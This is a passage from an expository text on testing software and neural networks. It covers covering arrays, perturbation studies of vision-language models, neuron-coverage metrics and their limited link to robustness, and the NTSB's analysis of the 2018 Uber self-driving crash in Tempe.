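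The conditions that cause failures are harder to list for some programs than for others. In the Apache reports, the same condition often appeared in several bugs, so a tester could have learned from earlier failures which factors to include. But Kuhn and Reilly found that almost every condition in the Mozilla reports was unique. A list of all the conditions from past browser bugs would have included few of the conditions that caused the next bug.

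NIST recommends using code coverage to check the list of values. If the tests in a full covering array don't run some branches of the program, the tester has probably omitted a value or drawn a class too broadly. This check works only when the program has a branch for the missing value, and the bill-splitting app doesn't have one.

Covering arrays also leave out the order of events. Test 110 crashes the app if the tester clears the list before tapping "split" but not if he clears it after, and the array does not specify the order. Kuhn and colleagues warned in 2004 that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events. NIST's handbook later added "sequence-covering arrays" for testing different orders, but the Therac-25 fault depended on both the order of keystrokes and the delay between them.

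Finally, 20,000 tests need an oracle, a way to tell whether each result is correct. Checking only for crashes takes the least work, but the handbook also suggests writing assertions into the program. These are statements of what must be true at a given point, such as "the number of diners is above zero". In tests of smart cards, assertions combined with covering arrays found 80% to 90% of errors.

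### The factors of a learned system's input

Testers can often find the factors of an ordinary program in its settings or specification, but a photograph or a sentence comes with no such list. The parts of a system can serve as factors, as when testers try combinations of operating system, browser and database. The same idea could apply to OpenAI's April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, which combined changes that the company had tested separately. To identify factors in the inputs themselves, researchers have tried describing the data, naming the skills a task requires, and making controlled changes to existing examples.

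Lanus and Freeman, in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (2025), describe the first approach, which they and others have developed at Virginia Tech. They measure the t-way coverage of a *data set*, treating each example as if it were a test. Their small illustration has four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | no | yes | ocean |
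| Wolf | yes | yes | woods |
| Otter | yes | yes | ocean |
| Owl | no | no | woods |

These cover 10 of the 12 possible pairs of values. No animal in the set both has hair and lays eggs, like a platypus, or both lays eggs and lives in the ocean, like a sea turtle. A model trained on this set gets no examples of either pair, and a test set with the same gaps would not show how the model handles them.

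The same calculation can compare two data sets. In one experiment, a model trained to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a model trained on the northern images did not do worse on the southern ones. The northern set covered 10% more of the southern set's pairs than the southern set covered of the northern set's. In another experiment, models tested on a modified set of handwritten digits performed better on images whose combinations of features all occurred in the training data.

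For photographs, the researchers use information recorded with the image, such as the hour, the season and the type of landscape. They test which of these matter by leaving a combination out of the training data, training a new model and checking whether it does worse on that combination. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, landscape and hour affected both how many aircraft the model found and how many of its detections were right. The season affected only how many aircraft it found, and the camera's maximum angle affected neither. This is a sensible way to check a list of factors, but it requires training a model for each combination and cannot reveal a factor that nobody recorded.

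CheckList, a method for testing language models that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, organises tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation or recognising names, and each column is one of three types of test. The first type is a simple case with a known answer. The second makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typing error. The third makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, adding a complaint to a review should not make the model rate it as more positive. Testers can see which cells are empty, but the grid doesn't require a test that combines a negation with a typing error, so a team could fill every cell and still miss an interaction failure.

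### Predicting combined changes from pairs

In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) asked whether testers could predict a model's accuracy under several changes at once without running all the tests. Their main experiment combined three changes, such as brightness, zoom and blur, each at six levels of severity including zero. This gives 6³ = 216 combinations: one with no change, 15 with a single change, 75 with two and 125 with all three.

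If the changes acted independently, multiplying the model's accuracy under each change would give its accuracy under all of them. A model that answers 90% of images correctly under the first change, 80% under the second and 70% under the third would answer 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% correctly under all three. Because changes often interact, TestifAI runs the 91 tests with at most two changes and trains a small statistical model on the results to predict those of the other 125.

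The researchers tried this on four image tasks and one language task, which was deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They report an overall error of less than 7% for combinations of three and four changes, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. The prediction was less accurate when all three changes were at the third level of severity or above, with an error of about 11 percentage points in the worst case.

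These results resemble NIST's finding that pairs account for most failures, but they concern average accuracy. An average can be nearly right even if the model fails on particular inputs that passed every simpler test. Arif and colleagues note that their method may go wrong when three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals, and suggest that developers who suspect this run a few tests with three changes.

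### Requests that pass every single change

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) counted those inputs. It tested four models that answer questions about photographs, using 1,500 questions in 441 versions each: the original, 20 that changed only the image, 20 that changed only the question's text, and 400 that combined one image change with one text change. The image changes were to blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast, each at four strengths. The text changes were typing errors, letters replaced by neighbouring keys, characters confused as in scanned text, altered spacing and punctuation, and altered capital letters. The models gave 2.6 million answers in all.

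In one example, the Qwen2.5-VL model gave the correct answer, "Black", when the photograph was slightly blurred. It also answered correctly when the question contained a few confused characters. With both changes together, it answered "Brown".

Wan and Wang then took only the questions that a model had answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes, and looked at how these fared under the 400 combinations:

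| Model | Questions that passed all single changes | Share of these that failed under some combination | Share of their combined tests that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.05% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 0.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.42% |

The two percentages for each model measure different things. A user who sends Qwen2.5-VL one of these questions with a randomly chosen combination of changes has about a 0.5% chance of getting a wrong answer. The 29% is the share of questions that failed under at least one of the 400 combinations, and those questions failed under about seven combinations on average. A failure rate of 0.5% would be smaller than TestifAI's margin of error.

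Some of the gap arises because 400 more tests give 400 more chances to fail. But 22% of Qwen2.5-VL's questions failed in two or more combinations, compared with about 5% expected if the failures had been spread at random. When Wan and Wang reran the two Qwen models' failures, about 90% occurred again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. They also reviewed 71 of the least certain cases, in which a question had failed only once, and confirmed 57. The models are small by current standards, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for larger ones.

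Testing only the most severe combinations still missed failures. Of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at full strength, 14% failed at some milder setting for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL. This is partly because each strength changes different letters in the question, so the strongest version does not include all the changes made in the weaker ones.

Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests for each question. The covering arrays treated the kind and strength of each change as four factors and covered every pair of values. The table gives the share of affected questions that each method found:

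| How the tester chooses 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Covering array for all pairs | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that failed most often on other models | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than chance, but worse than the simple rule of starting with the strongest changes. NIST's argument for testing each combination once depends on a combination that triggers a fault once triggering it every time. This is roughly true of a program that divides by zero. But combining image blur with neighbouring-key typing errors, the worst pairing for Qwen2.5-VL, caused a failure in only 4% of the cases where each change alone had been harmless. A tester would need to try that pairing on about 73 different questions for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Whether it fails also depends on the photograph and the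 question, which the list of factors does not describe.

The most successful method uses the fact that different models tend to fail under the same combinations, and does not rely on a theory of how the failures arise. It also worked on images that were not used to choose the order. Its drawback is that it needs earlier results, which took more than 300,000 runs of the other three models to collect. A developer who has kept the full test results of previous models has already done most of that work.

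## Neuron coverage: counting what a test activates inside a network

A tester can count which parts of a program run during a test, as code coverage does, instead of listing the factors in an input. Applying this idea to neural networks makes sense only if it works for ordinary code, meaning that test sets with higher coverage find more faults.

### Does higher code coverage find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, examined five large open-source Java programs, including a database and a charting library. They randomly drew sets of tests from each program's own tests, with 1,000 sets of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on, for 31,000 sets in all. They then used a tool to plant thousands of small faults in the programs, such as a reversed condition or a deleted call, and counted how many each set caught.

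Inozemtseva and Holmes found that the correlation between statement coverage and the share of faults caught always fell when they compared only test sets of the same size. They measured it with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Without controlling for size, τ ranged from 0.81 to 0.95 across the five programs. But larger test sets run more code and also catch more faults, so size alone could produce this correlation. Among test sets of the same size, τ fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, and from at least 0.80 to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for dates and times.

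Stricter measures did no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes infer that the MC/DC requirement for the most critical aircraft software may add cost without adding quality. Their data hardly support this, because that software must reach 100% coverage and their test sets rarely reached high coverage. Some earlier studies found that coverage begins to matter only when it is very high. Inozemtseva and Holmes reply, fairly, that an effect that appears only at 90% is no use to most developers, but it could still matter to developers of flight controls.

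Rahul Gopinath and colleagues reported a more favourable result the same year in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared about 200 test suites from different projects and found that statement coverage was a better predictor of the share of planted faults a suite caught than block, branch or path coverage. The two results are compatible. Tests that run only a fifth of a project's code miss every fault in the rest, so coverage separates neglected projects from well-tested ones. It is a much weaker guide to which of two equally large test sets for the same program will catch more faults. Members of both teams, including Gopinath and Holmes, later worked together on a study (Chen et al., 2020) that compared coverage-based testing with random testing and with testing based on planted faults, and proposed a way to judge how well a set of test goals represents a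 given fault.

### Counting active neurons

A neural network passes its input through layers of small computing units called neurons. Each neuron combines the numbers it receives from the layer before and passes on a number of its own. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting how many neurons a test set activates. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold t, which the tester chooses. The neuron coverage of a test set is then

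(neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons in the network)

(The formula printed in *DeepXplore* asks for this on every input, but its text and calculations ask for at least one.)

Suppose a network that tells cars from faces has just four neurons, which respond to wheels, the colour red, noses and glasses. Real neurons seldom match single features so neatly. A tester shows it three photographs and records each neuron's output:

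| Neuron | Blue car | Red car | Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Noses | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Glasses | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the blue car activates one of the four neurons, so coverage is 25%. The red car activates a second neuron and the face a third, which brings coverage to 75%. The tester can see that no photograph has activated the neuron for glasses and look for one that might. But the figure depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.75 the same three photographs cover 50% of the neurons, and at 0.25 they cover 100%, although nobody in them wears glasses.

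Pei and colleagues motivate neuron coverage with a picture of a clown. If a red nose makes the network mistake a face for a car, ordinary tests will rarely reveal the error, because few photographs activate the neurons for "red" and "nose" together. But neuron coverage does not require both neurons to be active at once. In the example above, the red car activates one and the face activates the other, so both count as covered. A test set could therefore score 100% and still miss the clown error, which would be an interaction failure like the one in the bill-splitting app.

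A measure that counts combinations of neurons would show the gap, but the number of combinations grows quickly. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) proposed a measure based on triples, each made up of two neurons from one layer and one from the next. LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits, has 268 neurons by Pei and colleagues' count and 651,720 such triples.

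### All of the code, few of the neurons

To show that code coverage is too easy to reach, Pei and colleagues tested networks for five tasks, three networks per task. They fed each network ten randomly chosen inputs and measured how much of its Python code ran and how many of its neurons exceeded a threshold of 0.75:

| Task | Code run | Neurons activated |
|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 100% | 26–33% |
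| Recognising objects in photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 100% | 17–20% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 100% | 10–29% |

A single input ran all the code in most of the networks. The experiment is good evidence against code coverage, but it doesn't show that neuron coverage is a good replacement, because a measure can be hard to satisfy without having much to do with failures.

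Larger test sets activated more neurons. The full test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, contains 10,000 images. It activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in the three digit networks. These networks have 52, 148 and 268 neurons, so 22, 35 and 44 stayed below the threshold on every image. All three networks still classified more than 98% of the images correctly. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* that a neuron no test activates may reveal a gap in the test set, or may be unnecessary.

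Usman and colleagues also measured neuron coverage for the same three network designs, using the same 10,000 images and threshold, and got 23.8%, 59.4% and 67.1%. The results probably differ because they trained their own networks and did not count exactly the same neurons. Two teams that run the same tests on the same program should get the same statement coverage, but a neuron coverage percentage means little unless the team explains how they calculated it.

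DeepXplore is also a tool for generating tests. It alters an ordinary input step by step to make one network disagree with others trained for the same task and to activate an inactive neuron. The other networks serve as the oracle, so people don't have to label each new image. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the tool darkened the photograph slightly. However, Sekhon and Fleming found inputs that all the networks got wrong in the same way, which the tool accepted as correct.

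How much neuron coverage contributed to the tool's success is less clear. In three runs on handwritten digits, Pei and colleagues compared the tool with and without the instruction to activate new neurons. The instruction raised coverage by just over one percentage point and led to 10% to 14% fewer disagreements between networks. They argue that these disagreements were more varied, because the new images differed 7% to 30% more from their originals. But they measured only how much each image changed from its original, and a set of images can all change a lot in the same way.

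### Finer measures

In *DeepGauge* (2018), Ma and colleagues proposed five further measures. Most of them use the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | After dividing each neuron's training range into k equal sections, the share of sections that the tests reach |
| Boundary coverage | How often the tests push neurons above or below their training range, as a share of all such possibilities |
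| Strong activation coverage | The share of neurons that the tests push above their training range |
| Top-k coverage | The share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test |
| Top-k patterns | The number of different combinations of most active neurons, taken across all layers |

These measures distinguish between test sets with equal neuron coverage. Usman and colleagues found that a tenth of the MNIST test set was enough to bring LeNet-5 to its maximum neuron coverage, while k-multisection coverage kept rising as they added images. Boundary coverage stayed below 1% on all three digit networks even with the full test set, because the test images closely resemble the training images and so almost never push a neuron outside its usual range. Boundary coverage could therefore plausibly detect novel inputs, but a low score is not necessarily a defect in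 a test set meant to represent ordinary use.

Other researchers adapted MC/DC to look for pairs of inputs that change one neuron in a layer and one in the next, while the other neurons in the earlier layer stay the same. On LeNet-5, the full MNIST test set scored between 8% and 15%, depending on how they defined a change.

### Coverage and robustness

Much of the criticism concerns robustness, meaning how well a network keeps giving the right answer when someone alters the input slightly. In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 100 image-recognition networks and calculated eight coverage measures for each. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation (−0.16 to −0.29) with one robustness score and no significant correlation with another.

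This is weaker evidence against neuron coverage than it looks. Dong and colleagues compared different networks, using one test set for each image collection, and showed that a network in which the standard images activate more neurons is no more robust. But a tester wants to know whether a test set with higher coverage will find more failures in the *same* network. Inozemtseva and Holmes made the equivalent comparison for ordinary code.

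In another experiment, closer to what a tester does, Dong and colleagues generated altered images that fooled the networks, added them to the training data and retrained the networks. A larger increase in coverage from the new images did not lead to a larger gain in robustness. They suggest that retraining a network differs from repairing a program. A programmer who corrects a line leaves the rest of the program alone, but retraining can change the whole network, so a test that exposed a failure in the old network may not lead to a better one.

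*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated and extended a 2020 study by Yan and colleagues, using nine networks and four image collections. Tools that searched for higher coverage found fewer failures than tools that directly calculated which small change to an image would most increase the network's error. Retraining on images that had raised coverage worked no better than retraining on images that had left it unchanged, which is hard to explain if coverage identifies the more valuable tests.

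One result favoured the coverage-based tools. They found fewer failures than the direct methods, but apparently different ones. Training a network on the failures that the direct methods found did not fix those that the coverage-based tools found, even when both were limited to the same kinds of change.

Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned the measure in a 2020 paper, *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* According to Yang and colleagues, Harel-Canada's team added the goal of activating more neurons to one of the direct methods, and the method became worse at producing images that fool the network. Pei and colleagues had seen something similar when their tool found fewer disagreements, but they had considered that loss acceptable in exchange for variety.

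High neuron coverage can also be very easy to achieve. Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments by Youcheng Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs activated close to 100% of the neurons. In their own tests of LeNet-1, the smallest digit network, two inputs reached 100%, and they kept finding many failures after that. Pei and colleagues obtained only 33% from ten inputs on a network of the same design, but they used a threshold of 0.75, while Sekhon and Fleming used 0. A tester aiming for 100% would have stopped after two images with the threshold at 0, but would still have been far from the target after 10,000 with it at 0.75.

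### Does coverage measure variety?

Defenders of neuron coverage can reply that it measures how varied a test set is, which is useful even if it is a poor guide to robustness. Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit each activated about 84 neurons and had about 74 of them in common. Two images of different digits shared only about 46. A test set with more kinds of digit should therefore activate more neurons in total.

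Usman and colleagues computed 14 versions of the coverage measures on sets of 800 images that contained one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits. Eleven of the 14 were highest for the set with all ten. The network's accuracy was between 95% and 98% on every set, so accuracy alone would not have shown that some sets were missing most of the digits. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 would not have shown this either, because it was 100% even for a single digit.

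The measures did less well at detecting a hidden defect. Usman and colleagues trained a network on tampered data so that it classified any digit as a 7 when a small white square appeared in the corner. They then replaced up to a tenth of a clean test set with images containing the square. Only five of the 14 versions of the measures rose, and neuron coverage did not. They conclude that many of the measures are not sensitive enough to variety or to defects, which seems too harsh given their result for variety.

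A simpler objection to the argument from variety is that anyone with labelled images can count how many different digits they show without looking inside the network. Coverage is more useful when the inputs have no labels, or when they differ in ways that the labels don't record.

### Language models

Nearly all of this work concerned images. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) describe *Antidote or Placebo?* as the first study of these measures on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They chose seven measures: neuron coverage, three from DeepGauge, two versions of a measure of how neurons within a layer vary together, and one that traces how neurons in one layer affect the next. They left out some measures based on combinations of neurons because these would take too long to calculate on large models. They report five models and four tasks in the introduction but list six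 of each in the methods section. Of the six tasks, four are classification, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and the other two are translation and summarising.

Ren and colleagues first asked whether coverage responds to errors or only to new inputs. They took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made small changes to them. Some changes were harmless: the model still gave the right answer when "How" became "Htow". Others fooled it, as when "medicine" became "medicwne". They then measured how much coverage rose when they added 5,000 texts of one kind or the other. The table gives the increase, in percentage points, for decoder-only models, the group that includes GPT-2 and LLaMA:

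| Measure | Adding harmless changes | Adding changes that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| k-multisection coverage (k = 100) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Boundary coverage rose by more than 20 points in both cases. A tester who saw such a jump would learn that the new texts were unusual, but not whether the model had handled them correctly. Neuron coverage did respond about twice as strongly to the errors in this group of models, but the difference was only 0.2 points in the other two groups.

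Across all measures and models, Ren and colleagues put the average difference at 0.32% in their summary and 0.28% in the running text, while the entries in their table average about 0.23 percentage points. The difference is tiny by any of these figures, since harmless changes alone produced about 95% of the increase. Many of the individual differences were statistically significant, so coverage seems to respond to errors, but too weakly to help a tester find them.

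Another drawback of the measure of how neurons vary together is that it can fall when a tester adds texts similar to those already in the set, because the added texts reduce the average variation. Statement coverage, by contrast, never falls when someone adds a test.

The results for variety were better. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with 5,000 made by slightly altering a small number of texts, and with a larger set made in the same way. Coverage should be highest for the different texts and lowest for the smaller altered set. This held in 26 of 33 combinations of measure, setting and model, and in 44 of 55 according to their tables when translation and summarising are included. For LLaMA-2, boundary coverage was 45% for the different texts, 36% for the larger altered set and 26% for the smaller one.

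Neuron coverage could help testers check whether their test cases are independent, as the zero-failure bound assumes. A developer who buys or generates a large test set may not know how many of its cases just reword others, and unusually low coverage for the set's size would be a warning that many do.

Coverage was also higher when the texts were split evenly between two categories. Ren and colleagues compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between that category and another. Coverage rose at each step in 30 of 33 configurations. For the model BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 59% to 68% with twice as many texts, and to 83% when half of the 5,000 came from the second category.

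Their last experiment used coverage to generate tests. Starting from 1,000 texts, a program made changes such as swapping in synonyms or altering the tense, until it had produced 10,000 new texts. In the guided versions, it kept changing those texts that had raised coverage. The table shows how many of the 10,000 fooled the classification models:

| Guidance | Texts that fooled the model |
|---|---|
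| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56%, and the introduction gives it as 3.35%, which matches nothing in the results. Only with all three measures together did the failure rate rise from 15.89% to 20.45%, which is a gain of 4.56 percentage points, or 29% more failures. Neuron coverage alone added 15 failures per 10,000 texts, and two runs of purely random changes would usually differ by more than that. The comparison keeps the number of texts equal but not the computing time, so a tester with a fixed amount of computing time might find as many failures by making more random changes.

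The models are old and small, dating from 2018 to 2023 and ranging from 12 million to 7 billion parameters. Ren and colleagues obtained similar results for models of 110 million and 7 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect the pattern to continue. But most of their tasks involve classifying short texts, while chatbots now hold long conversations and carry out work over many steps. Longer texts could also make the calculation less reliable, because Ren and colleagues average each neuron's output over the whole text. A neuron that outputs 1.0 on one word in a hundred and 0 on the others would average 0.01 and count as inactive, even if that word determined the answer.

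### A line, a neuron and a user's situation

Pei and colleagues present neuron coverage as the counterpart of code coverage, but activating a neuron is much less informative than executing a line. A test either runs a line or skips it, but a neuron produces some output on every input. Usman and colleagues note that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and that differences in behaviour come from the neurons' values. The tester has to decide which values count as activation, and no threshold marks the point at which a neuron starts to perform its function.

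A programmer can also read a line of code to find out what it does. If no test has run the branch for foreign currencies, the programmer can read the condition and write a test with a bill in yen. A neuron that no test has activated, such as neuron 31, usually has no readable condition like this. A tool like DeepXplore can construct an input that activates it, but that input may be a picture or sentence that no user would send.

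Running a line of code once can test it fairly thoroughly if the line does the same thing every time. But a neuron's effect depends on which other neurons are active, so one activation tests it in only one of a vast number of contexts. For example, a neuron for "red" may work perfectly when the network identifies cars but contribute to a mistake about clowns.

Neither measure records which situations users get into. Exam questions about law, medicine and cooking might activate nearly all of a chatbot's neurons without testing what happens when a user asks for a letter to a landlord and corrects the rent halfway through. Testing that request would activate neurons that are already covered, just as the bill-splitting app crashed while running lines that had already run.

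To find such gaps, a developer needs to know how people use the model. The developer could run a sample of real conversations through it and list the neurons that users activate but the test set does not. A long list would suggest that users do something the tests leave out. Someone would still have to read the conversations to find out what, because harmless typing errors raise coverage almost as much as errors that fool the model.

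## The Tempe crash: a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk

Developers of self-driving cars try to list and test the situations a car will meet on the road. Neither code coverage nor neuron coverage records these situations. The list can omit even a well-known one, such as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group operated the car, a modified Volvo with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

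### From detection to impact

The car sensed its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted where the object would go from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. For example, the software gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane.

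The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It assigned no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could still predict from their speed that they would cross.

The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. She was walking from the car's left towards its lane:

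| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
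| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

Each prediction would have been reasonable for a parked vehicle or for a cyclist riding with the traffic. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software deleted them each time it reclassified her. It never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later she had moved too far for that plan to work.

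The software then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The software was supposed to check the hazard during the delay while the employee took over, but it didn't warn her that the delay had begun. After the delay, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision with the braking Uber allowed, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact it sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

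### A crossing that Uber expected

The software could have predicted her crossing if it had recognised her as a pedestrian throughout, so the NTSB's finding that the design did not consider jaywalking pedestrians is slightly too strong. Near a crosswalk, the software would presumably have given a pedestrian the goal of crossing even with no record of earlier positions. The wrong prediction therefore came from the combination of where she crossed and the changing classifications. The software might well have passed a test in which an easily recognised dummy crossed the same stretch of road.

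Uber expected people to cross outside crosswalks. It trained its test drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which played jaywalkers. Drivers told investigators that they "routinely" met jaywalkers while the cars drove themselves, although a later passage of the NTSB report says "occasionally". The road's median had a brick pattern that looked like a path, next to signs telling people to use the crosswalk. That June, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on a stretch of about 500 feet without a sidewalk, though a nearby concert probably raised the number.

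The crash therefore meets both parts of the definition of expected but unanticipated use. The people who trained the drivers had prepared for jaywalkers, but the software was designed not to assign jaywalkers a goal, and apparently nobody had worked out what would happen if it also kept reclassifying them.

The fault lay only partly in what the system had learned. Engineers leave tasks like recognising a person behind a bicycle at night to training, but the rules about goals and earlier positions look like ordinary design decisions. Someone who knew that people jaywalk could have read those rules and asked what the car would do, but nobody can read a single neuron in a trained network that way.

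Uber's cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times. Even if those trips had been independent, failure-free tests of one unchanged system, the zero-failure bound would have allowed a failure rate as high as one in 17,000 trips. The trips were not such tests, because a person was ready to take over on each one. A driver who braked for a jaywalker when the software failed to do so prevented a crash but also kept the failure out of the crash records, much as the protective circuits did on the Therac-20. Those records listed 37 crashes and incidents in the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The company would have had to study the takeovers to learn how its software handled jaywalkers.

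After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In the company's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation shows that the repair worked on the case it was built for, but not how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

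### The employee and the missing safeguards

The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

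Uber had weakened several safeguards. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed video from the camera pointed at the driver, and it had no dedicated safety manager. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, in 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got a similar result with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

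Blaming the employee alone would repeat the mistake that Leveson and Turner warned against. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching for failures in an automated system, and worse when failures are rare. So in the formula p × (1 − c) from the Therac-25 case, reducing p, how often the system fails, can also reduce c, the share of failures that a safeguard stops. If developers halve the failures from 2 to 1 in 10,000 trips, but drivers grow bored and catch 80% of them instead of 90%, the crash rate stays at 1 in 50,000 trips.

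### Describing roads and situations

Developers of self-driving cars first define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a car is meant to drive itself, such as the roads, area, speeds and weather. In Tempe, Uber limited its cars to mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph. It allowed driving at night but excluded heavy rain and snow. The crash happened within all these limits, on a dry, lit road, because the limits described the road and the weather but not what people might do there.

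The domain is still useful because narrowing it takes a developer less time than repairing software. In 2026 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, recalled software that could let its cars drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy. NHTSA also reports that Waymo restricted freeway driving after learning that its cars could enter closed freeway construction zones.

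Developers list what can happen within the domain in a scenario catalogue. An entry usually starts as a description in words, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". Engineers then choose the factors to vary and a range for each, and finally the exact values to run in simulation or on a track, as Volvo did with its 20 variations. Scenario coverage is the share of the catalogue, or of the value combinations within an entry, that the tests include.

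Suppose an entry for crossing pedestrians has four factors: three kinds of lighting, three walking speeds, three things the person might be pushing or carrying, and two places to cross, at a crosswalk or away from one. That makes 54 combinations, and a tester needs at least nine tests to cover every pair of values. If the tester doesn't list crossing away from a crosswalk, the tests can cover 100% of the listed pairs without including anyone who does it, just as tests of the bill-splitting app could leave out the empty list. Even all 54 combinations might not reveal the Tempe fault, because none of the factors describes how often the software changes its classification.

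Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. They combined a fixed list of 14 behavioural competencies with a broader search. The system showed 6 of the 14 and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed several unsafe scenarios that nobody had known about.

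An international standard, ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise although no part has broken, including those from foreseeable misuse. It sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers know of the scenario, and the car handles it safely | Engineers know of the scenario, and the car can cause harm in it |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has identified the scenario, but the car would handle it safely | Nobody has identified the scenario, and the car could cause harm in it |

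Developers are supposed to shrink both hazardous areas until the remaining risk is acceptable. For a known hazard, they can change the software or narrow the operational design domain, then test again. To find unknown hazards, they have to explore, for example by running varied simulations or driving long distances on public roads.

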